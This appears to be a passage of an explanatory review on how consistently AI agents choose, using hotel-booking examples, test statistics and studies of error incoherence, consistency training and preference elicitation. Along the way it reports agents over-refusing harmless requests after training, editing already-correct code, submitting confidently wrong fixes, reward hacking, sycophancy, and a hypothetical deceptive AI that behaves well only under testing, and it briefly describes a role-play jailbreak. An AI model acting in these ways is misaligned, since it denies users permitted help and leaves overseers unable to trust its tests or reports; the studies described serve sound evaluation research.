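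Some mismatches are understandable because two features can matter almost equally. In the quarter of cases where the top two features were closest, the model's answer differed from the estimate 42% of the time, compared with 11% where one feature clearly dominated.

Reasoning improved the match for both GPT-5 models and for Qwen3 14B on all three topics. The match got worse for Ministral 3 14B, but the researchers had to use a separately trained version of that model for reasoning, so reasoning itself may not be the cause.

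The estimated weights are a simplified description of how a model chooses, so Freedman and Toni also checked them by changing the options. They used 314 cases in which the model had named one feature and the weights identified another. Removing the feature the model had named changed its choice 36% of the time, while removing the one identified by the weights changed it 59% of the time. A user who wants to know why an agent prefers the Kimpton may learn more by changing the price or the location and asking it to choose again than by asking for its reasons.

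## Why does inconsistency make an autonomous agent hard to predict?

Any forecast based on tests assumes that an agent will choose in deployment as it did in testing. Different kinds of inconsistency undermine this assumption in different ways.

Suppose a tester asks an agent to "book a good hotel" and it books the voco for $148. If the agent isn't repeatable, it might book the Kimpton for $281 next time, and the tester needs more runs to learn how often that happens. If the agent isn't invariant, repeating the same prompt isn't enough, because a customer who writes "find me somewhere nice pls" might get the Kimpton every time. If its preferences aren't coherent, the tester could know which hotel it picks from every pair and still not know which one it will book, because that depends on which two it compares first.

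In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) formally state the assumption that requests in the test and in use come from the same distribution, meaning that each kind of request is equally common in both.

### Two agents with the same error rate

An agent that makes an acceptable choice 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of making 100 acceptable choices in a row (0.99¹⁰⁰), assuming the choices are independent.

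The same 1% error rate could instead come from particular wordings. Suppose each customer always phrases requests in one style, and 1% of styles cause a lapse every time. The two agents have the same average error rate, but the second agent's lapses all fall on the customers who use those styles.

| | Lapses strike at random | 1% of wordings always cause a lapse |
|---|---|---|
| Average lapse rate | 1% | 1% |
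| Runs of 100 decisions with no lapse | 37% | 99% |
| Average number of lapses in a run that has any | 1.6 | 100 |
| Chance that 30 random wordings, tested ten times each, show no lapse | 5% | 74% |

The last row assumes that the testers use the same mix of wordings as customers. If only hurried, abbreviated requests cause lapses and the testers write tidy sentences, their tests won't reveal the problem, however many they run.

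When runs share a hidden condition that affects success, they are more likely to all succeed than independent runs with the same average success rate, and a retry after a failure is less likely to succeed (*Measuring the Unmeasurable*, 2026).

Real agents fall somewhere between the two columns. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed results on 228 software tasks from METR, an organisation that tests AI agents. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports their finding that an agent's repeated runs of a task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. If the runs were independent, the figure would have been about 60%. Failures therefore cluster on particular tasks, though this evidence doesn't show whether they also cluster on particular wordings.

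### What 300 clean tests establish

If an agent had a 1% lapse rate, 300 independent tests would show no lapses only about 5% of the time. A tester who sees no lapses in 300 tests can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. After n tests with no lapses, the upper limit at the same confidence level is about 3/n.

Passing all 300 tests gives less assurance than it seems to. An agent with a lapse rate of 0.5% would pass them all 22% of the time, yet it would lapse at least once in 39% of runs of 100 decisions. For 95% of such runs to be free of lapses, the lapse rate would have to be about 0.05%, and supporting that claim would take about 6,000 tests without a lapse.

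The tests must also be independent. Testing 30 wordings ten times each gives 300 results, but only 30 independent observations of how the agent responds to wording. The upper limit on the share of wordings that always fail is therefore about 10%, not the 1% that 300 independent tests would give.

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the two sources of uncertainty. If a tester runs each of M tasks N times, the variance of the measured success rate is:

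(variance between tasks + average variance within a task / N) / M

Running each task more times shrinks only the second term. In one of their examples, an agent succeeds 20% of the time on three quarters of tasks and 80% of the time on the rest. By the formula, running 50 tasks once each gives a standard error of 6.7 percentage points. Running each of those tasks 100 times, or 5,000 runs in total, reduces the error to 3.7 points. Running 200 different tasks once each reduces it to 3.4 points with only 200 runs. The formula assumes that the tasks are a random sample of those the agent will face. If they aren't, as Milletarì and Kundu point out, repeating them can't make the sample representative.

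Jones and colleagues developed a way to forecast failures too rare to appear in a test. A request that has never produced a harmful answer still has some probability of doing so, and for many requests they can calculate it from the probabilities the model gives to each token. The method extrapolates from the ten riskiest requests in a test to the riskiest request in a much larger set. When they used 900 test requests to forecast the highest risk among 90,000 requests in use, 86% of the forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

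The tests used Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old, but the principle should carry over to newer models. The method forecasts the effect of rarer requests from test results on more common requests of the same kind. It can't forecast the effect of kinds of request that the test left out.

### From short tests to long tasks

Developers often test agents on shorter tasks than customers give them. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed a simple way to extrapolate from short tasks to longer ones. If an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, with length measured by the time a person would need, then doubling the length squares the chance of success. An agent that completes half of all one-day tasks would complete a quarter of two-day tasks.

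Ord has since concluded that the failure rate falls as a task goes on, and has withdrawn the hypothesis. Zhao argues that the data can't establish this either, because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose half of tasks carry no risk and the other half carry a 10% risk at each step. The average risk starts at 5% per step. After 20 steps, most of the risky runs have already failed, so the average risk among the remaining runs is about 1%, although no task has become safer.

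Zhao also tested whether agents do the same steps equally well in short and long tasks. Qwen3 8B repeatedly multiplied and added to a starting number, using lists of numbers in the prompt. In the first experiment, it got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in 573 of 800 when the task continued to step 48. With gpt-oss-20b, accuracy on the first 48 steps was 32 percentage points lower in a 96-step task. The longer lists in the prompt accounted for much of the effect.

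The task was artificial and had right answers, and both models are small. Still, it gives a reason to doubt that an agent that handles a list of ten hotels well will treat those ten hotels the same way in a list of 100.

### Do agents fail consistently or erratically?

An agent's errors are easier to anticipate if it makes the same ones each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how far models' errors follow a pattern by splitting them into two parts:

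error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one. Variance is how much its individual answers scatter around that average. "Error incoherence" is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and approaches 1 if its mistakes have no pattern.

The measure is easiest to understand for coding, where automated tests check the agent's work. If the agent's code passes a test in a fraction p of its runs, the error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). Error incoherence is the variance divided by the error, which equals p, the chance that a failed test would pass if the agent tried again.

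The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), repairs to real software (SWE-bench), and questions about safety, such as whether the model would accept changes to its objectives. They collected at least 30 answers per question. For GPQA and MMLU, they also varied the example questions in the prompt, so those results reflect both repeatability and sensitivity to context.

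#### Longer reasoning and more actions

The researchers sorted questions by how long a model reasoned about them or how many actions it took. On every kind of task, errors were less consistent on questions where the model reasoned longer or took more actions.

Harder questions take longer, which could explain the pattern, so Hägele and colleagues compared runs of the same question that were longer than the median with those that were shorter. The longer runs had much higher error incoherence but about the same accuracy. In contrast, a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4.

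#### Larger models

On MMLU, larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions but less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy.

In another experiment, the researchers trained very small models, with up to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the models grew, bias fell faster than variance, which means that their grasp of the goal improved faster than their reliability in reaching it.

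The study also includes a 2023 survey in which one group of people ranked AI models, animals, people and institutions by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. Only 11 people did the ranking, so this is weak evidence about anything except how people use the two words.

#### Averaging answers

Averaging several answers, known as ensembling, reduced variance without affecting bias. With o4-mini on GPQA, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers averaged, up to the maximum of 32. An agent can average its answers to a question, but it can't average most actions, such as paying for a hotel.

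### Criticism of the "hot mess" study

Hägele and colleagues concluded that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are likely to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. RobertM argues in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026) that their experiments don't support this conclusion.

One objection to error incoherence as a measure is that a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would score almost the maximum, even though it hardly ever went wrong. The score can also get worse as an agent becomes easier to predict. Under the coding formula, if an agent's pass rate on a test rises from 50% to 90%, its error incoherence rises from 0.5 to 0.9, but the chance that two runs agree also rises, from 50% to 82%.

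RobertM also objects that in most of the experiments, larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones. One of the study's researchers replied in the comments that this depends on how the experiments are weighted, but accepted that the term "incoherence" had caused confusion and that the blog post had overstated some implications. In the revised post, Hägele and colleagues use the term "error incoherence" and describe its relationship with intelligence as inconsistent.

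The finding about length is stronger, and the researchers call it their most robust. More mistakes don't automatically raise error incoherence, which falls if a harder test lowers an agent's pass rate from 90% to 50%. The finding therefore doesn't follow just from longer tasks producing more mistakes, although a commenter on RobertM's post called it obvious for that reason.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* (2026) offers a better alternative explanation for why answers vary more in longer runs. On some questions, a short argument may support only one or two answers, while a long argument could support several. The extra variation would then come from the question, not from long reasoning making the model erratic. Under either explanation, an operator could still treat an unusually long run as a warning sign.

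The main limitation for research on preferences is that measuring bias requires a right answer. A tester can measure how often an agent switches between the voco and Kimpton hotels, but can't tell how much of that switching is error without knowing what the customer wanted. Hägele and colleagues had the same difficulty with open-ended safety questions, where they could measure only how much the answers varied. Variation also isn't always a fault, since in some games the best strategy is to choose at random so that an opponent can't anticipate the next move.

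### When every run fails in the same way

Consistent behaviour can hide a failure. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) had four models attempt 50 software repairs from SWE-bench five times each. Mehta calls a task a silent failure if the agent submitted a code change in all five runs but none of the changes passed the project's tests.

| Model | Runs with a submission | Runs that resolved the task | Silent failures (of 50 tasks) | Share of unsuccessful runs that were silent failures |
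|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97% | 65% | 7 | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 4 | 16% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 19 | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 33 | 80% |

A monitor that checked only whether the agent finished would rank GPT-5 first and Gemini last, although Gemini fixed more bugs. Checking whether the runs agreed wouldn't help, because they also agree when they fail silently.

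In one task, the Astropy library was wrongly converting a kind of data, and the solution was to remove the conversion. Claude misread the request as asking for a warning about the conversion and spent 30 to 50 steps on it in every run. GPT-5 made the same mistake in about seven steps.

Mehta concludes that agents repeat the same misreading of a request instead of making random errors. The Astropy case fits this conclusion well, but the evidence across all tasks is less clear. The text of the failed changes overlapped by 18% to 39% between runs, compared with 1% for changes for unrelated tasks. Any two attempts at the same bug are likely to edit the same part of the code, so some of that overlap would occur even if the agent misread the request differently each time.

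Of GPT-5's 139 unsuccessful runs, 95 were on tasks that it never solved. If the error-incoherence formula is applied to whole tasks, variance could account for at most about a quarter of its errors. This is compatible with the "hot mess" study, because Hägele and colleagues' main finding was that errors become less consistent as runs get longer, not that most errors are inconsistent. Mehta's results weakly support that finding, since silent failures were more common when runs were short.

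In a second experiment, agents made another consistent error. Mehta repaired the code before giving agents the original bug report, so the right response was to change nothing. Depending on the model, agents edited the correct code in 60% to 90% of runs. The test used only ten tasks, but the result matters for any agent that can spend money or delete files, because people can mistake a tendency to act unnecessarily for diligence.

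### Can a trader exploit an incoherent agent?

The money pump is the standard argument that incoherence is costly. The agent in the earlier example paid $1 for each swap from Queens to the Kimpton, to the voco and back to Queens. If it would pay up to $20 per swap, a trader could repeat the cycle and take almost $60 each time.

An agent that looks ahead can avoid some of these losses. Suppose the trader leaves as soon as the agent refuses an offer. When the agent holds the Kimpton, it can foresee that moving to the voco will lead it back to Queens. It prefers the Kimpton to Queens, so it refuses the offer, having paid $1 for a room it likes better.

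Foresight doesn't protect the agent if the trader always makes three offers, whatever the agent says. At the last offer, the agent will swap whichever room it holds. So if it holds the Kimpton with two offers left, it will end up with the voco if it refuses and Queens if it accepts. It prefers Queens, so it accepts. The same reasoning leads it to accept the first offer, and it ends up back in Queens with $3 less, having foreseen every step. To avoid the loss, it would need to choose a plan at the start and stick to it.

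The argument is weaker against an agent whose preferences are incomplete but don't form a cycle. Suppose the agent can't rank the voco against the Kimpton because it doesn't know whether the customer cares more about price or location. It prefers the voco with free breakfast to the voco without, but it can't rank either option against the Kimpton. A trader could then persuade the agent to swap the voco with breakfast for the Kimpton, and then the Kimpton for the voco without breakfast. The agent has no reason to refuse either swap, but after both, the customer has the same hotel without the free breakfast.

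The agent can prevent this by never accepting an option that is worse than one it has already given up. After giving up the voco with breakfast, it would refuse the voco without breakfast and keep the Kimpton. It never has to rank the two hotels, so an agent can avoid this kind of exploitation without a complete utility function.

The rule requires the agent to remember past offers. An agent that starts each session afresh can't do this unless its developer keeps a record. The rule also makes the agent's choices depend on its history. An agent that would normally swap the Kimpton for the voco may refuse because of an offer it received an hour ago. A tester who saw only the two hotels might call this inconsistent, although the agent is protecting its customer.

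A money pump also requires a trader who knows the agent's cycle and can make offers in the right order. Rearranging a list of products is much easier, so sellers are more likely to exploit position bias than a preference cycle.

### Is a consistent agent safer?

Consistency is desirable only if the agent's aims are acceptable. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) contrasted an AI that steadily pursues the wrong goal with one that pursues no consistent goal. The steady one may be more dangerous because each of its actions can build on the last. If a harmful plan needs 50 consecutive steps and an erratic agent has a 90% chance of following it at each step, the agent will complete the plan only about 0.5% of the time.

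In reply to RobertM, the "hot mess" researcher similarly argued that if a model's errors are mostly variance, any unintended goal it pursues is less likely to persist over time or be the same in every copy of the model. The researcher excluded from this argument goals that training had rewarded by mistake, which a model might pursue very consistently.

The argument works for harms that require sustained effort, but many harms require only one action, such as deleting a database or paying a fraudster. An agent that does this once in 1,000 decisions has a 74% chance of passing 300 tests and a 63% chance of doing it at least once in its next 1,000 decisions. An agent that did it at every opportunity would probably fail the first relevant test, and the developer could correct it before release.

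That advantage disappears if the bad aim doesn't show up in tests. RobertM argues that the study largely assumes there is no deceptive AI, one that behaves well while researchers are measuring it. The researcher replied that such an AI would count as biased, because it would consistently produce an outcome nobody wanted. That is true of its behaviour in use, but researchers would estimate its bias from tests. Such an agent could have coherent aims and still violate the forecast's basic assumption.

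Consistency therefore makes tests more informative, but it doesn't make an agent safe. A consistent flaw is usually easier to manage than an inconsistent one when the agent has limited access and its actions are reversible. But good test results are weaker evidence about a highly capable agent that might conceal its aims, and consistency could make a hidden aim more dangerous.

### Many copies of one model

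When thousands of customers use agents built on the same model, a tendency that is minor in one agent can affect all of them at once. Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 1% chance of making a bad choice on a given day. The expected number of bad choices is ten, but the variance depends on how closely the agents' errors are related:

variance = n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × r]

Here n is the number of agents, p is each agent's chance of a bad choice and r is the correlation between any two agents' errors. If the errors are independent, the number of bad choices per day has a standard deviation of about 3, and more than 20 in a day would be very rare. With a correlation of only 0.1, the standard deviation rises to about 32. With a correlation of 1, all 1,000 agents make a bad choice on 1% of days and none do on the rest.

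A new phrase on a popular website could trigger the same misreading in every copy of an agent on the same day. A seller who found a phrase that swayed one copy could use it on all of them.

Repeatability can make the problem worse when many agents use the same model. Suppose the model gives a 51% probability to booking the voco hotel and 49% to the Kimpton. At a temperature of 1, 1,000 agents will make about 510 bookings at the voco and 490 at the Kimpton. At temperature zero, the model always picks the more probable option, so all 1,000 will try to book the voco. Each booking might be reasonable on its own, but together they could fill the hotel and push up its price.

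Using several different models spreads the risk only if they fail on different tasks. The overlap in Mehta's experiment implies that Llama also failed silently on about 17 of the 19 tasks where GPT-5 did. Llama failed silently so often that chance alone would have produced an overlap of 12 or 13, so the excess is real but modest. Seven tasks were silent failures for at least three of the four models, and on eight tasks all four models failed every run.

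## What makes a model's choices more consistent?

Developers can make an agent's choices more consistent by standardising the question, combining several answers, changing the model itself or telling it more about what the user wants. The first two methods work with any model and need few resources. Training can improve consistency more, but it may also teach a model to ignore details that should affect its choices, or to apply a bad preference in more situations.

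### Standardising the question

Before the model chooses, a program can replace the customer's exact words with a fixed template that lists each hotel's price, guest score, stars and location in the same way every time. "Book a good hotel pls" and "reserve a nice hotel" then produce the same prompt, so typos and synonyms can't change the choice. The program can also convert every duration to minutes and every price to one currency, so the model doesn't have to make the comparisons between units that Sasaki and colleagues found unreliable.

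A template makes choices more repeatable, but those choices may still depend on which template is used. In Buchanan and Foster's tests, Llama 3.1 8B looked cautious about risk in one format and almost indifferent to it in another, so a developer's choice of format can affect how much risk an agent takes for a customer. A template can also leave out relevant information, such as the purpose of a trip, in which case the agent will book the same room for a honeymoon as for a work trip.

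Listing hotels in a fixed order, such as alphabetically, hides position bias without removing it. The agent can check for this bias by asking the model twice and reversing the order the second time. If the model picks the same hotel both times, its preference is strong enough to outweigh the position effect. If it picks whichever hotel is listed first, the agent needs another way to decide, such as asking the customer.

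### Voting over several wordings

An agent can also put the question to the model in several wordings and follow the majority. Suppose a model always gives the same answer to the same wording, but 70% of possible wordings lead it to the voco and 30% to the Kimpton. If the agent picks five wordings at random, the chance that at least three favour the voco is:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 84%

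| Wordings in the vote | Chance of booking the voco | Chance that two separate votes agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 58% |
| 5 | 84% | 73% |
| 15 | 95% | 90% |

The vote removes much of the scatter between wordings, but it doesn't correct an error that all the wordings share. Suppose the customer would prefer the Kimpton, and the model leans towards the voco because it gives too much weight to price in every wording. The middle column then shows how often the agent books the wrong hotel, and voting has raised that from 70% to 95%. Averaging answers had the same limit in Hägele and colleagues' study.

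A majority vote over several wordings of a decision can only remove an inconsistency if the wordings differ in whatever causes it. Hwang and colleagues took a majority vote over ten answers to each version of a decision, but all ten were answers to the same wording, and reframing the decision still often changed the majority answer. Similarly, a vote won't remove position bias if every wording lists the same option first.

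*Against All Likelihood* (2026) suggests a stricter rule, which is to vary a question's context and keep only the parts of the answer that never change. The paper says this can expose the effects of framing but not errors that run through a model's whole training data. Finding those requires other models, outside information or experiments. It also says that requiring agreement across too many contexts may leave nothing useful. In the hotel example, all five wordings would agree only 17% of the time.

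A milder rule is for the agent to ask the customer whenever the vote splits three to two. In this example, it would ask about 44% of the time and book the voco in 94% of the remaining cases. If 95% of wordings favoured one hotel, it would ask only about 2% of the time. The agent therefore asks mostly about choices where the model has no clear preference. The rule doesn't help when the votes share a strong bias, because they won't be close.

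### Reducing framing effects inside the model

Hwang and colleagues also developed VALIGN, a method that reduces framing effects by changing a model's internal calculations while it runs. It doesn't retrain the model, but it does require access to its activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. It has three parts:

1. The system prompt, which holds the model's standing instructions, tells it to set aside urgency, vividness and emotional pull and to rely on its core values.
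2. The researchers ask the model what values it uses to make decisions and record its activations about two thirds of the way through its layers. From these they calculate a direction, w, meant to represent its values. When the model later reads a decision, they push its activations in that direction.
3. They compare the activations for framed and unframed versions of the same decisions and find the four directions in which vividness and time framing move them most. They then remove the part of the activations that lies along those directions.

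If h stands for the original activations and α for the strength of the push, the new activations are:

h′ = (h + αw) − the part of (h + αw) along the four framing directions

The table shows how often reframing flipped the choices of three small open-weight models.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 28.6% | 21.9% | 32.3% |
| Instruction to be objective | 50.7% | 52.3% | 53.1% |
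| System prompt about values only | 20.8% | 21.0% | 22.0% |
| Full method | 13.2% | 18.2% | 21.1% |

For Qwen, the system prompt alone produced nearly all of the improvement. The instruction's position mattered, since it did little for Llama and Mistral when the researchers put it before or after the question rather than in the system prompt. With the full method, the remaining flips were about as common as those that neutral paraphrases had caused without the method.

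Telling the models to be objective or to reason step by step made their choices much less stable. Hwang and colleagues conclude that these prompts amplify framing effects. But choosing at random between two options would also produce flip rates near 50%, so the prompts may have just made the answers more erratic. The models could also write only 150 tokens when asked to reason, so this is weak evidence about modern reasoning models. In Ajayi and colleagues' ladder tests, reasoning usually made choices more coherent.

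Changing its answers less often didn't always make a model more accurate. Some of the test questions had correct answers. On those about medical triage, the method raised accuracy by up to 8 percentage points. On those about conflicts between a person's duties, it raised Qwen's accuracy by up to 16.5 points but lowered Mistral's by up to 18.8. Hwang and colleagues suggest that pushing a model towards its own values can interfere with judging which duty matters more.

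### Training a model to ignore irrelevant cues

Consistency training teaches a model to give the same answer to related prompts. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, used it against sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong, and against jailbreaks. A jailbreak is text added to a harmful request to get around a model's safety training, such as an instruction to play a character who never refuses.

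One version, bias-augmented consistency training, records the model's answer to a clean prompt. The researchers then add an irrelevant cue to the prompt, such as "I like answer A", and train the model to give the same answer. Nobody has to write the target answers, and the examples don't go out of date when the developer updates the model.

The other version, activation consistency training, penalises the squared distance between the model's internal activations for the two prompts, measured over the text that both prompts end with.

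Irpan and colleagues tested four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both methods reduced sycophancy, and training on the answers did so without lowering scores on the MMLU knowledge test. Training on the answers also cut the success rate of one set of jailbreaks against Gemini from 67.8% to 2.9%. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) extends the approach to other parts of the model and to more attacks, including sustained pressure over a long conversation.

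The main side effect was that Gemini refused more harmless requests that looked harmful. After training on answers, the model answered 75.5% of these harmless requests, and jailbreaks succeeded 5.7% of the time on average across two tests. After training on activations, it answered 88.3% of them, and jailbreaks succeeded 38.1% of the time on average. The researchers expect adding examples of harmless requests to the training data would help. They also warn that a model might learn to ignore too much.

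The same technique could teach a shopping agent to choose the same product regardless of where it appears on the page or how the customer spells the request. These experiments don't test that, because they measure correct answers and refusals, not choices between acceptable options.

### What training for sameness can cost

A model that learns to ignore misleading cues may also ignore helpful ones. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B with four kinds of consistency training, including both of those above. They then added hints to multiple-choice questions that the models got wrong without a hint. Each hint pointed to either the right answer or another wrong one.

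Before training, the models followed both right and wrong hints more than half the time. Afterwards they followed both far less often, and the right hints lost about as much influence as the wrong ones. The training rewards this because the easiest way to give the same answer with and without a hint is to ignore every hint. Earlier tests used only wrong hints, so they missed the drop in how often the models followed right ones.

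The training's effect also depended on where the hint appeared. In all the training examples, the hint came before the question. Gupta and colleagues found that, for hints that were originally about equally persuasive, activation training removed 82% of the harmful effect on Llama when the hint came before the answer options, but only 17% when it came after. Varying the position during training made the protection more even across positions, but the models still couldn't distinguish good hints from bad ones. Using the correct answers to choose the training examples mostly weakened the protection.

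Both models are small and answered without reasoning. Gupta and colleagues also point to a more promising approach by Qian Wang and colleagues (2026), who made hints correct half the time and rewarded the right answer whether or not the hint was correct. Models trained this way still performed well when the hint was correct.

Ignoring the user's opinion could do more harm in matters of preference than in matters of fact. "I think the answer is B" is poor evidence about a chemistry question, but a model trained to disregard it might also disregard "I like the Kimpton" when booking a hotel, where it needs to know what the user likes. Training against inconsistency is safer when the change in the prompt carries no information about what the user wants, such as a typo or a change of units.

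Consistency training can also reinforce a fault that the model already has. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) gave seven open-weight models various faults and then applied seven kinds of consistency training, for a total of 602 runs. The faults included sycophancy and reward hacking, in which a model exploits loopholes in how its work is scored.

| Average change in how often the fault appeared | Reward hacking | Sycophancy |
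|---|---|---|
| Training on answers | −48.5 points | +10.0 points |
| Training on activations | −55.2 points | +18.8 points |

Irpan and colleagues found that the same two methods reduced sycophancy. Africa and Mani attribute the difference in results to how the models behaved before training. Irpan and colleagues' models mostly gave good answers to clean prompts, so training spread good behaviour. Africa and Mani's models were already sycophantic, often even in their answers to clean prompts.

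Africa and Mani also suggest that training suppresses faults that vary from case to case and strengthens those that take the same form everywhere. Reward hacking took many forms in their tests, while sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of agreement and praise. Other methods, which train a model on answers it generated and then selected or revised, also increased sycophancy more often than they reduced it. On average they raised it by about 20 points in Llama models without post-training but hardly changed it in the post-trained versions, so the risk may be smaller for ordinary assistants.

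A preference for expensive hotels could spread in the same way. If a model answers the standard request with the Kimpton, every training example will mark the Kimpton as the correct choice, and the model will learn to book it even for wordings that used to lead to the voco. Its choices will become more consistent but cost the customer more. Africa and Mani advise developers to correct stable faults before consistency training and to test the model again afterwards.

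### Using the axioms of rational choice as a training signal

Consistency training compares pairs of prompts, so it can miss contradictions that appear only across several choices. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) proposes a way to penalise those contradictions as well. A program would generate choice problems, collect the model's answers and calculate a penalty based on how far they are from satisfying the axioms of rational choice. Training would then reduce that penalty. Nobody would have to label the right answers, because the program only checks whether the model's answers are consistent with one another.

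Andrews describes three penalties, the first of which applies to stated probabilities. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance that a flight will be late and a 60% chance that it will be on time. It should then pay up to 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the flight is late, and the same for one that pays $1 if it isn't. A trader could sell it both tickets for $1.20 and pay out exactly $1. The profit is 20 cents on two $1 bets, so the penalty is 0.10. The penalty would be zero if the two probabilities added up to 100%.

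The second covers spending, with the model dividing a budget between goods at various prices. The penalty is one minus the critical cost efficiency index. In the earlier example of museum tickets and meals, the index was 0.90, so the penalty would be 0.10. The index can miss a violation when one bundle costs exactly as much as another, but drawing the prices at random makes this practically impossible.

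The third checks whether beliefs and preferences fit together. The model spends a budget on claims that pay out in different circumstances, such as rain or dry weather. Suppose that when rain claims cost twice as much as dry-weather claims, it buys claims that pay $80 if it rains and $40 if it stays dry. When the prices are swapped, it swaps the payouts too. A cautious buyer would make the first purchase only if rain were at least twice as likely as dry weather, and the second only if dry weather were at least twice as likely as rain, so no single belief about the weather fits both purchases.

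The program measures the violation by ignoring small differences between payouts and raising the threshold for what counts as small until the contradiction disappears. Here it disappears only when a payout must be more than double another to count as larger, which gives a penalty of 0.5.

The program can also word each problem in several ways and check all the answers together, so that the penalty covers contradictions caused by rewording. Andrews recommends giving the model one role for each set of questions, because a retired investor and a young one can reasonably make different choices. This leaves some room for the model's choices to vary with context when they should.

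The theorems behind the penalties guarantee that if a penalty is zero, some set of beliefs or preferences explains all the answers tested, but not that those beliefs or preferences are good. For example, a model could avoid the spending penalty by always splitting its budget equally between two goods, whatever the customer wanted. Andrews therefore presents the penalties as an addition to other kinds of training.

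The proposal doesn't include a training run. The closest evidence from economic choices comes from Buchanan and Foster, who fine-tuned a Llama model with a penalty for reacting to a worse third option. After training, the model reacted much less to such options. Andrews also cites Chandak and colleagues (2025), who found that rewarding a model for accurate forecasts made its probabilities more consistent with each other, even though the training didn't directly target consistency.

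### Telling the agent what the user wants

Stating the user's trade-offs leaves fewer decisions to the model's own preferences. For example, the Kimpton costs $133 more than the voco, and its guest score is 0.2 points higher. At the values Kireyev estimated for 20 models, that difference in score alone could be worth from about $14 to $214, so the choice of model could decide whether the Kimpton is worth the extra money.

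Now suppose the customer says that a Times Square address is worth up to $50 extra, another star is worth $30 and small differences in guest score don't matter. The Kimpton is then worth up to $80 more but costs $133 more, so the agent should book the voco. The instruction also makes the choice less close, so wording and position are less likely to reverse it.

People often find it hard to describe their trade-offs, though. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested whether an AI agent learns more from written instructions or from examples. In their experiment, 267 people each made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries, then wrote instructions for an agent that would choose for them. They could earn money from the agent's choices, so they had a reason to write carefully. The participants then made 13 similar choices themselves, which the researchers compared with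 those Claude Opus 4.5 made for them.

| What the agent knew | Choices that matched the person's own |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| A description that Claude wrote from the 13 earlier choices | 73% |
| The 13 earlier choices | 74% |

Just two earlier choices worked as well as written instructions, provided the choices weren't too easy. Two easy choices, such as picking between a lottery and a clearly better one, raised the match to only 68%. Claude's descriptions worked almost as well as the choices, so the problem seems to be what people write rather than the use of written instructions. GPT-5.4 wrote less useful descriptions, but it matched people as well as Claude did when it used Claude's descriptions.

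People don't always repeat their own risky choices, so a perfect match isn't realistic and the possible gains are limited. A standard economic model fitted to the same 13 choices matched 75%. The experiment covers only lotteries, and it measures how well the agent matched each person, not how consistently it chose when the researchers reworded the question.

Examples led to a better match for 46% of participants, while instructions worked better for 28%. When one method worked better than the other, participants correctly picked which would suit them 56% of the time, which is not clearly different from guessing.

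An agent could use both instructions and examples, but the two pointed to different choices in about a quarter of cases. When they conflicted, Claude followed the instructions in 67% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 49%. A user who switched models could therefore get different choices from the same information. A developer could avoid this by stating which source takes priority, or by having the agent ask.

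A model may not follow even clear instructions. Yamin and colleagues told GPT-5 how to weigh medical errors, and its decisions sometimes shifted in the wrong direction. For important limits, the developer can put the rule in the payment program instead of the prompt. If the program rejects any room above $200 a night, the agent can't book the Kimpton at $281, however the prompt is worded or ordered.
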